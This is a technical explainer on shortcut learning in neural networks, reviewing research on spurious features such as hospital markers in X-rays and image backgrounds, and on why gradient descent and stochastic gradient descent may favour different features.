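# Shortcut learning in neural networks, and why gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent can find different solutions

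## What shortcut learning is, and how the two training methods differ

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a neural network classifies by a feature that merely correlates with the label in the training data. The network does well on similar data but badly where that correlation doesn't hold. Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data, so the feature it uses depends partly on the training method, and perhaps on whether each training step uses all of the data or a small random sample.

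In a well-documented case from radiology, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). On new scans from these two systems, the network reached an AUC of 0.931. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) On scans from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data for this network, the AUC was 0.815. Much of the higher score came from identifying the hospital. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans, and ranking scans by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The hospital is also easy to identify from a scan. Another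 network, trained only to identify the hospital, recognised 99.95% of NIH scans, helped by metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image.

The Indiana set held only 39 positive scans, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A controlled version of the experiment is more convincing. Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and NIH. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on scans from those two hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on scans from the two hospitals and 0.641 on scans from Indiana.

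### How a shortcut differs from overfitting

A shortcut is usually defined as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. This definition comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sorts the rules a network might learn by which tests they pass. An overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails on new data from the same source. A shortcut works on new data from the same source but fails on shifted data, where the feature it relies on is no longer associated with the label. The intended rule works on both kinds of data.

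In one toy example, a small network is trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network classified new images with the same layout accurately, but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their location. It could also have classified the training images by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give correct answers on images from the same source, so a test set of such images can't show which rule the network learned.

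Holding back part of the data, the standard guard against overfitting, therefore does not protect against shortcut learning. Zech and colleagues held back some of their scans and stopped training when the score on those scans stopped improving. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test data often carry the same correlation as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere.

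A core feature is a property of the input that determines the correct label wherever the task comes up. A shortcut feature, which many papers call a "spurious feature", predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Whether a feature is core or a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is a shortcut for classifying the bird but would be the relevant feature for classifying its habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those that careless data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature on the pictures of only one class.

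*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three definitions of shortcut learning in use. They are based on failure under shifted data, the lack of a causal link to the label, or fragility under small adversarial changes to the input. The paper proposes a fourth, which compares features in pairs.

### Recent cases

Newer systems still learn shortcuts. The University of Warwick's March 2026 press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, describes a study of more than 8,000 patient samples across four cancers. Networks that predict molecular markers from microscope images reached just over 80% accuracy on some tasks, but tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, gives about 75%. The networks' accuracy fell substantially within single subgroups, such as high-grade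 breast cancers, where the correlated feature no longer helps.

Language models can use grammar as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of models, on facts worded so that each subject area always had its own sequence of parts of speech. The 13-billion-parameter model then scored 0.94 on facts in their usual pattern and 0.40 on the same facts in a pattern from another area. It still scored 0.93 on the usual pattern when key words were swapped for their antonyms, which changes the meaning but keeps the pattern. Random words of the right part of speech lowered the score to 0.13, so the pattern alone was seldom enough, although Shaib and colleagues report a model that answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". OpenAI's GPT-4o also fell from 0.69 to 0.36 on a sentiment task, but they call this result speculative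 because they could not confirm what data the model had trained on.

A user's stated opinion can also act as a shortcut. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade solutions to mathematics problems, each followed by a remark such as "I think this solution is correct". In the fine-tuning data, one of the remarks accompanied 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. On test data with the association reversed, the average AUC was 0.062, far worse than guessing, against 0.688 for models fine-tuned on balanced data. The same models scored 0.113 without fine-tuning, so most of the reliance on the stated opinion was evidently there beforehand.

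### Measuring the reliance

Researchers measure reliance on a shortcut by building datasets in which they control the shortcut. Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), uses images from a standard collection of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green. The task is to classify each digit as below five or not, and the colour usually matches the label.

A classifier that uses only colour is right whenever colour and label agree. If they agree on 90% of the training images, it scores 90% on an ordinary test set, 50% on one with random colours, and 10% on a reversed one, where they agree on only 10% of images. A perfect digit reader scores 100% on all three. If a network goes by colour on a share *r* of the images and gets the rest right from the digit, its accuracy is 1 − 0.1*r* on the ordinary test and 1 − 0.9*r* on the reversed one. Moving from no reliance on colour to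 complete reliance lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on the ordinary test and ninety on the reversed one, so an ordinary test reveals little about how much a network relies on colour.

The original recipe flips the label at random on a quarter of the images, so even a model that reads every digit correctly gets only 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label on 80% of the images in one part of the training data and 90% in the other. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the reversed test, which is strong evidence that the model relied on colour. But this version is poorly suited to comparing training methods, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so any method that lowers the training error will tend to use it. A fair comparison needs a task in which the core feature fits the training labels at least as well as the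 shortcut does.

Waterbirds is such a task. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, usually the background that matched the type of bird. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. These images and those of landbirds on water are minority examples, meaning training examples on which the shortcut feature points to the wrong label. Some papers call them bias-conflicting examples. Label and background define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

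With standard training, the network classified every training image correctly, including the minority examples. On test images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, the scores were 94.8% and 41.1%. The average stays high because the worst groups can be tiny. If a group makes up 1.2% of the data, as waterbirds on land do in training, getting 40% of it wrong lowers the average by about half a point.

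### Two ways to take a step

Write θ for the network's weights, *N* for the number of training examples, and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example *i*, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the label. Training tries to lower the average loss,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta).$$

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Gradient descent (GD) computes the gradient over the whole training set at every step:

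$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch *S* of *B* examples at each step and uses their average gradient in place of the full one:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in S_t}\nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

The gradient noise is the difference between the batch's gradient and the full-data gradient. It averages to zero because every example has the same chance of entering the batch, so SGD moves in the right direction on average. Suppose a batch has *B* examples, drawn independently, and a single example's gradient has variance *V* around the full-data gradient. The sum of the *B* gradients then has variance *BV*, and dividing the sum by *B* divides the variance by *B*², which leaves *V/B*. Going from batches of 32 to batches of 512 therefore divides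 the variance by 16 and the typical size of the noise by 4. Programs usually draw batches without repeats, which multiplies the variance by (*N* − *B*)/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of training examples. This factor is close to one for small batches and zero when the batch is the whole training set, which makes SGD the same as GD.

Waterbirds illustrates the noise. Its 56 images of waterbirds on land together carry 1.2% of the weight in the full gradient. With an illustrative batch size of 32, about 69% of batches contain none of these images, and in a batch with exactly one, that image carries 3% of the weight. The images therefore have a small, constant weight in every GD step, while in SGD they have no weight in most steps and a larger weight in the rest, with the same average. SGD also takes many more steps in each pass through the data, and a careful comparison has to control for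 this separate difference.

### Why the training method has a choice

This matters because many settings of the weights can fit the data. Modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. The pneumonia network had almost seven million weights and fewer than 155,000 training scans. Each example imposes a condition on the weights, and when there are far more weights than conditions, most directions in weight space remain free. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that infinitely many solutions have zero training error, and that they differ in how well they do on new data.

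The smallest example has two weights. Let the output be *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*s*, where the core feature *c* is +1 or −1 and always equals the label, and the shortcut *s* is +3 or −3 with the same sign on every training example. Any weights with *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1 reproduce the labels exactly. The pair (1, 0) uses only the core feature, (0, ⅓) only the shortcut, and the training loss is zero for both. GD on the squared error, starting from zero, ends at (0.1, 0.3), where the shortcut supplies nine tenths of the output. Show this model an example with *c* = +1 and *s* = −3 and it returns −0.8, the wrong sign. (SGD ends at the same point here, since every example pushes the weights along the same line.)

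Adding a single minority example to the training set would fix the toy model, because only the weights (1, 0) fit that example along with the rest of the data. A large network can instead keep the shortcut for most images and use some of its spare weights to memorise the few exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes this tendency in overparameterised models. Perfect training accuracy on Waterbirds with 60.0% accuracy on the worst test group is consistent with such memorisation.

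A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit the data and not others. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) observes that most solutions that fit the training data do badly on new data, yet gradient-based training seems to find ones that do well. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) adds that changing the algorithm, or even one of its settings, can change the bias. The learning rate and batch size are two such settings. A common explanation, which *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) repeats with some caution, is that mini-batch noise helps training escape sharp minima, which are low points in the loss with steep walls around them.

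However, doing well on new data usually means data from the same source, where a shortcut also does well. Li and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on batch size. Their own claim is about shifted data. Using evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread through a population, they argue that full-batch GD favours shortcut features and mini-batch SGD favours core features. There are reasons to doubt this. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports almost identical behaviour from a stochastic method and a full-batch one, though it didn't test for shortcuts. The networks that learned the hospital and the background in the experiments above were also trained with mini-batch SGD. *Fishr* (2021), a later paper that used the same set-up as the Colored MNIST experiment, reports that the network there trained on batches of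 25,000 images, half the data. Shortcuts therefore appear with both small and very large batches, so if batch size matters, it can only be by changing how likely they are.

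## Why easy features are learned first

How readily a network uses a feature depends partly on how easy the feature is to extract from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease "availability" and distinguish it from "predictivity", which is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. In photographs of birds, the background may predict the label slightly less well than the bird does, but it fills more of the picture and so may be more available.

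### Varying predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set a feature's predictivity and availability separately. Each example started from two random numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number matched the label with a chosen probability, which is the feature's predictivity. This was 0.9 for the core feature and at most 0.9 for the shortcut. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two results to make the input. Raising the shortcut's amplification makes it more available without changing its predictivity.

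Even the best possible classifier for such data may make some use of the shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues subtracted its reliance on the shortcut from the network's. An eight-layer network trained by SGD with batches of 64 relied more on the more available feature when both features were equally predictive. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network favoured it even though the core feature was more predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, was enough to produce it.

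Here neither feature is always right, and a single linear rule has the lowest squared error. Scaling a feature up only scales its best weight down, so its contribution to the output stays the same. In the two-weight linear model, the larger feature supplied nine tenths of the output, but there both features fitted every label, so the training method determined how much each contributed.

The size of an object in a picture has the same effect as amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle whose colour carried the shortcut and a square whose colour carried the core feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, became more biased as the circle grew. On Waterbirds images, they kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99. As they raised the background's predictivity, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for the best statistical classifier. Enlarging the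 bird, cutting out patches of background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy. Without such interventions, the idea of availability could easily become circular, with a feature counting as available simply because networks overuse it.

Their mathematical analysis covers a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 0.85 to μ = 1.04, so the network would be more sensitive to a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 than to a core feature with 0.9 if the shortcut's amplification were more than about 1.24 times the core feature's. The derivation assumes classes with very little spread and simplifies the network's kernel, which is explained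 below, so it shows the direction of the bias but is only a rough guide to its size.

A linear model can also favour the shortcut early in training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the core feature has strength β_c and always matches the label, while the shortcut has strength β_s and matches the label on a share *p* of examples. The shortcut gets a larger weight than the core feature early on if β_s(2*p* − 1) > β_c. When GD starts from zero weights, the first step gives the core feature a weight proportional to β_c and the shortcut a weight proportional to β_s(2*p* − 1), because the examples where the shortcut is wrong cancel part of the gradient from the examples where it is right. At 90% agreement, the shortcut must therefore be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature to get the larger weight. With squared error, this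 lead is temporary because the only exact fit uses the core feature alone.

### Simplicity bias

Some features are hard to extract because a complicated rule connects them to the label. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple functions of the input before, or instead of, complex ones. Researchers had used it to explain why networks do well on new data, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also do harm.

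Shah and colleagues made inputs with 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to determine the label. On one coordinate, a single threshold separates the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes occupy five alternating bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds. A robust classifier would combine all the coordinates. To find out which coordinates trained networks used, they shuffled a coordinate's values between examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' ranking score from 1.0 (perfect) to 0.5 (guessing). Shuffling all 49 complex coordinates left the score at 1.0.

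The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten zero or one to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

Networks sometimes relied on a simple feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple coordinate allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex coordinate, now with seven bands, allowed 100%. Networks scored about 95% on test data and used only the simple coordinate. When Shah and colleagues removed it, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. They had searched over learning rates, batch sizes and two other settings, choosing the networks with the best validation accuracy. Shortcuts often go undetected on ordinary validation data, but here any network that used the complex features would have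 had higher validation accuracy. Still, Shah and colleagues caution that some version of SGD might succeed where their search failed.

They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The theorem covers a fixed number of steps with batches that contain a constant fraction of the data, so it applies to the start of training with very large batches. It doesn't show what happens in long training runs with small batches.

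Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier theory applied only to very specialised datasets. Their own theorem covers datasets with any number of features, where a single threshold can separate the classes on only one feature and the features are independent of each other within each class. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up using only that feature. The theorem concerns gradient flow, which is full-batch GD with infinitely small steps, so extreme simplicity bias can arise without any gradient noise. They also found that networks trained on Waterbirds depended on only a small part of the variation in the images.

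The bias towards simple functions may come largely from the network's design. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as a preference that exists even before training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the argument that ReLU networks with random weights already have this bias, so gradient descent can't be the source. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adds that specially designed units can produce a bias towards complexity instead. If the design is the main cause, changing the batch size would leave much of the bias in place.

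The amount of data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description includes a fixed number of bits to specify a rule, plus extra bits to correct the rule on each example. If the core rule takes *C* more bits to specify than the shortcut but saves *D* bits per example, it gives the shorter description once there are more than *C*/*D* examples.

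Suppose the core rule is always right and takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, using it adds 0.47 bits per label, so the core rule gives the shorter total description above about 21,000 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to about 124,000 examples. More data can also make things worse, because it can become worthwhile to learn a complex shortcut that predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on a variant of Colored MNIST moved through the sequence of solutions this theory predicts.

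A different training method can also reduce the bias, at least in simple cases. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on the joined images in successive rounds with a modified form of gradient descent. Networks from later rounds extracted substantially more information from the photographs. But in a harder test on shifted data, combining networks trained this way gave no clear improvement over combining ordinary ones.

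### Why some patterns are faster to learn

Near the start of training, it is possible to work out which patterns in the labels a network will fit first. The tangent feature of an example is the gradient of the network's output on that example with respect to the weights, written ∇f(*x*ᵢ). If two examples have similar tangent features, a change in the weights that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. The tangent-feature kernel, usually called the neural tangent kernel, is the table of inner products

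$$K_{ij}=\langle\nabla f(x_i),\nabla f(x_j)\rangle.$$

Let *r*ᵢ be the label minus the output on example *i*, and let the loss be half the average of *r*ᵢ². A GD step then adds (η/*N*) Σⱼ *r*ⱼ∇f(*x*ⱼ) to the weights. For a small step, the change in each output is roughly the inner product of its tangent feature with the change in the weights. This gives

$$f_{t+1}(x_i)-f_t(x_i)\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_j K_{ij}\,r_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{t+1}\approx\left(I-\frac{\eta}{N}K\right)r_t.$$

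An eigenvector of *K* is a pattern of errors across the examples that this multiplication shrinks without changing its shape. Each step multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ/*N*, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue shrinks about ten times as fast.

In this picture, the eigenvalue corresponds to availability, and predictivity determines how much of the labels the pattern accounts for. Suppose that the labels are +1 and −1 and that colour, also written as +1 or −1, matches them on 90% of examples. The part of the labels that lies along colour is then 0.8 times the colour. If colour has a large eigenvalue, the outputs soon approach 0.8 for one colour and −0.8 for the other. They have the correct sign on 90% of the examples, and the network can correct the rest only through slower patterns. (Learning the shortcut can also hold back the core feature, by shrinking the errors that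 drive learning.)

While the kernel stays roughly constant, SGD's average outputs match GD's, because the average SGD step equals the GD step. Both methods therefore start with the same bias toward the shortcut. Their average outputs can differ only as the tangent features change.

The remaining task is to identify the leading eigenvectors. Li and colleagues address it with a theorem for a two-layer ReLU network at initialisation. They approximate each entry of the kernel by

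$$\hat h(u)=\frac{3}{4\pi}u^2+\frac12u+\frac{1}{2\pi},$$

where *u* is the inner product of the two inputs. If the middle term dominates, the kernel is about half the table of inner products between inputs, and the two tables have the same eigenvectors. Those eigenvectors follow the directions in which the inputs vary most. A feature that accounts for much of the variation in the raw data, such as colour or background, then gets a head start.

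The theorem limits how far apart the two sets of leading eigenvectors can be. It requires every input to have length one. It also requires a gap δ > 0 between the *r*-th and the next eigenvalue of the input table. With ρ as the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, the sine of the largest angle between the two leading *r*-dimensional spaces is at most

$$\frac{3}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{1+(N-1)\rho^2}{\delta}.$$

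The proof also assumes that the inputs average to zero, which the theorem's statement leaves out. We must also exclude the pattern that is equal on every example, because the constant term in the approximation gives it an eigenvalue of roughly *N*/2π, which can exceed the leading eigenvalue from the data. Excluding this pattern does little harm, since it only moves all the outputs up or down together.

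The bound is also weak for data with many similar inputs. Even if the gap is as large as a quarter of *N*, the bound exceeds one when any two inputs have an inner product above about 0.72. It is then uninformative, because a sine can never exceed one. Thousands of images of the same few digits will almost certainly include such a pair, so the theorem makes the head start plausible for Colored MNIST but doesn't prove it. Li and colleagues provide better evidence by checking the tangent features at initialisation directly. They found that the two leading components mostly reflect colour, as do those of the raw images.

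### How much of the variance belongs to the digit

Li and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the images each feature explains. In their version of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label on 90% of images. When they divided the images by colour, the difference between the two group averages explained 25.43% of the total variance. Dividing them by digit, into below five and five or above, gave 16.61%, so colour explains more of the variance, but apparently not much more.

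However, most of the digit groups' share of the variance comes from colour. One digit group is 90% red and 10% green, and the other is the reverse. If the groups are equally large, the difference in average colour between them is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the difference between pure red and pure green. Variance scales with the square of this difference, so colour alone would give the digit groups 0.64 × 25.43%, or 16.3%. That would leave about 0.3 percentage points of the reported 16.61% unexplained by colour.

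The colour groups likewise inherit a little from the digits. Let *A* be colour's own share and *B* the digit's, both in per cent. If the two effects are perpendicular, as they are when colouring just puts the shape in the red or the green channel of the image, then

$$A+0.64B=25.43,\qquad B+0.64A=16.61.$$

The solution is *A* ≈ 25.1 and *B* ≈ 0.6. Colour's own share is therefore more than forty times the digit's, a much larger gap than the published percentages suggest, which strengthens the case that colour has a head start. The images contain much more information about the digit than *B* measures, because *B* compares only the average image of the digits 0 to 4 with the average image of the digits 5 to 9, and averaging blurs their shapes together. Most of the information is in the differences between individual shapes, and a network has to combine many weaker directions to use it.

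### When the first preference changes

The feature a network learns first does not always remain dominant. On Colored MNIST without added noise, Li and colleagues found that their network learned colour quickly at first, but the digit later became dominant.

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, worked out the whole course of such a change for a linear classifier with very many input dimensions. They trained it by SGD on one new example at a time. The examples form two clusters, centred on opposite sides of zero. Knowing the cluster is enough to predict most labels, so the cluster is the shortcut, while another direction in the input determines every label. Write *v* for the squared distance of the centres from zero, suitably scaled, and Δ for the variance within a cluster. The times needed to learn the two features are then

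$$\tau_{\text{shortcut}}=\frac{1}{\eta(v+\Delta)},\qquad \tau_{\text{core}}=\frac{1}{\eta\Delta}.$$

The inputs have variance *v* + Δ along the line between the clusters and Δ in every other direction, so the classifier again learns faster along directions with more variance. In one example with *v* = 16 and Δ = 0.1, the core feature takes 161 times as long to learn as the shortcut. The classifier first aligns almost perfectly with the shortcut, which gets 90% of examples right, and later almost perfectly with the core feature. Gradient noise doesn't cause this switch. In the equations, it affects the overall size of the weights, but their components along the two features change as they would under the average gradient.

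The preference can also move between subpopulations that follow slightly different rules. In one case Jain and colleagues describe, the larger group has 75% of the examples and a variance of 0.1, and the smaller group has 25% and a variance of 0.5. The classifier at first does better on the larger group, where the shortcut is more helpful. It then does better on the smaller group, because examples with more variance have a stronger effect on the weights, before finally favouring the larger group again. With small learning rates, the final preference depends on each group's share of the examples multiplied by its standard deviation, which is 0.24 for the larger group and 0.18 for the smaller.

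Experiments with small nonlinear networks showed similar reversals. Jain and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. One group of digits made up 10% of the data but had five times the contrast of the other. The network learned the high-contrast group faster at first but ended up doing better on the more common, fainter group. The researchers found a comparable reversal with photographs.

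These results show that a network can stop relying on the feature it relied on first, but this is easier in the linear theory than it often is in practice. In the theory, every training example is new, so the classifier can't reduce its error further by memorising the exceptions to the shortcut, as a large network can. It has to learn the core feature instead.

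## How a learned shortcut holds back the core feature

Examples that a network already classifies confidently have little effect on its further training. Once a shortcut is enough to classify most of the training data, little gradient remains for learning the core feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, using a simple model in which a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one.

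### How the gradient shrinks

Most classifiers train on the logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy. Let *y* be the label, +1 or −1, and let the margin *m* be the label multiplied by the network's output. The margin is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The loss on one example and its gradient are

$$\ell=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \nabla\ell=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,y\,\nabla f(x).$$

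The fraction determines how strongly the example affects the weights. It falls from 0.88 at a margin of −2 (a misclassified example) to 0.5 at 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5.

Suppose both features take the values +1 and −1, and a share *q* of the training examples are minority examples. A network that has learned only the shortcut minimizes its loss by outputting log((1 − *q*)/*q*) in the direction the shortcut indicates. With 10% minority examples, this output is about 2.2. Each majority example then contributes 0.1 of its maximum gradient, and each minority example contributes 0.9. Weighted by the groups' shares of the data, the gradient for the core feature is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. It was 0.5 at the start of training, when every margin was about zero, so learning the shortcut has reduced it to 36% of its initial size. With 1% minority examples, it falls to 4%.

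Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the general factor, which is 4*q*(1 − *q*). They assume that one part of the network has already learned the shortcut as well as possible and that the rest still outputs almost nothing. (Squared error gives the same factor in this example, so the slowdown is not peculiar to the logistic loss.)

Although few, the minority examples contribute half of the remaining gradient and keep the shortcut's weight from growing further. If there are no minority examples, or if the network memorises them, the majority margins can keep rising and the gradient for the core feature goes to zero.

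Qiu and colleagues tested the slowdown on strings of +1s and −1s. In one set of experiments, the core feature was the product of ten entries and the shortcut was the product of four others. Products of more entries take longer to learn, so the researchers could adjust each feature's complexity by changing the number of entries. Simpler shortcuts delayed the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The strength of the correlation between the shortcut and the label made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay increased sharply. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. With limited training data, networks that learned the core feature more slowly also performed worse at the end of training.

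### Starvation as a property of the trained network

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points in two dimensions. When no straight line could quite separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a line could separate them by a narrow gap, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, penalties on large weights and a different optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary.

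Their theory applies to networks whose tangent features stay fixed during training. It divides the tangent features, multiplied by the labels, into independent directions, each with a strength *s*. Let *z*₂* be the trained network's response to the second feature. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0,$$

which means that making the first feature stronger weakens the final response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for two weakly coupled features when the first is the stronger one and training uses the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights. The theorem concerns the end of training. As *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, they do not explicitly show gradients shrinking along the way.

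Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which penalises the square of the network's output instead of the size of its weights. This stops the network from becoming extremely confident from the shortcut alone, so the examples keep contributing to the gradient. On the reversed test of Colored MNIST, it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, where a network that read the digits perfectly would get 75%. The network still learned colour. With the digits removed, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, but it was much less confident, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty using the test data, as was usual for this task, and they present the result only as evidence that the penalty gives some control over which features a network learns.

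### When the core feature alone would be enough

Longer training may not make up for a weak gradient. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a preference for the shortcut can persist even when the core feature alone could bring the training loss as close to zero as desired.

Their task has 300 input coordinates. One is the core feature, which always equals the label. Another is the shortcut, which is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label on 90% of training examples. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with the logistic loss and tested it on data where the shortcut had the right sign only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, with a final loss of around a billionth. Its test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes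 through the training set. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, and on about 30% of those where it disagreed.

Puli and colleagues attribute the preference for the shortcut to the margins. Simplicity bias can't explain it, because both features are linear here. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, and on data like these their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least one. The shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, so it can supply the same margin with a tenth of the weight.

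A model that relies on the shortcut can still fit the minority examples by using the noise. Suppose there are 2,000 training examples, ten of them minority examples, and 1,000 noise coordinates. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squares is 1. A shortcut weight of 0.1 contributes only 0.01 and gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1. The model can correct the ten minority examples by adding each one's noise, multiplied by its label and by 0.002, to the noise weights. Each example's noise has a squared length of about 1,000, so its margin rises by about 2. The noise weights add only 0.04 to the sum of squares, for a total of 0.05.

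The squared weights sum to 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature. The noise weights also shift the majority margins at random, typically by about 0.2, so all the weights must be somewhat larger to keep every margin above 1. Their squares still sum to far less than 1, so the smallest solution consists mostly of the shortcut and memorised noise.

Puli and colleagues prove a general version. Let *n* be the number of training examples, *k* the number of minority examples, *d* the number of coordinates and *B* the size of the shortcut. For large enough *n*, the shortcut contributes more to the maximum-margin solution than the core feature does, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*), if

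$$k<\frac{n}{10},\qquad d\ge C_1k\log(3n),\qquad B>C_2\sqrt{d/k}.$$

The model then does no better than chance on new minority examples. The result does not require overparameterisation, which many accounts treat as a cause of shortcut learning. The theorem's statement does not specify the constants *C*₁ and *C*₂. The experiment had about 100 minority examples, which is right at the limit of the first condition, and it meets the second only if *C*₁ is below about 0.37.

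It is also unclear how much this limiting solution matters for networks in practice. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tracked the last layers of image and language networks as they trained on fixed features. After ten times the usual number of steps, these layers still had not reached the maximum-margin solution. The smallest margin in a group was also a poor predictor of test accuracy on that group. Margins may still matter in such networks, but a theorem about the limit of training doesn't establish what happens when training stops long before that limit.

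### Making the margins equal

A model that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, while one that relies on the shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than minority ones, unless it uses noise to make up the difference. Puli and colleagues prove that if their linear task has more training examples than coordinates, a model can give all the examples the same positive margin only if it uses the core feature alone.

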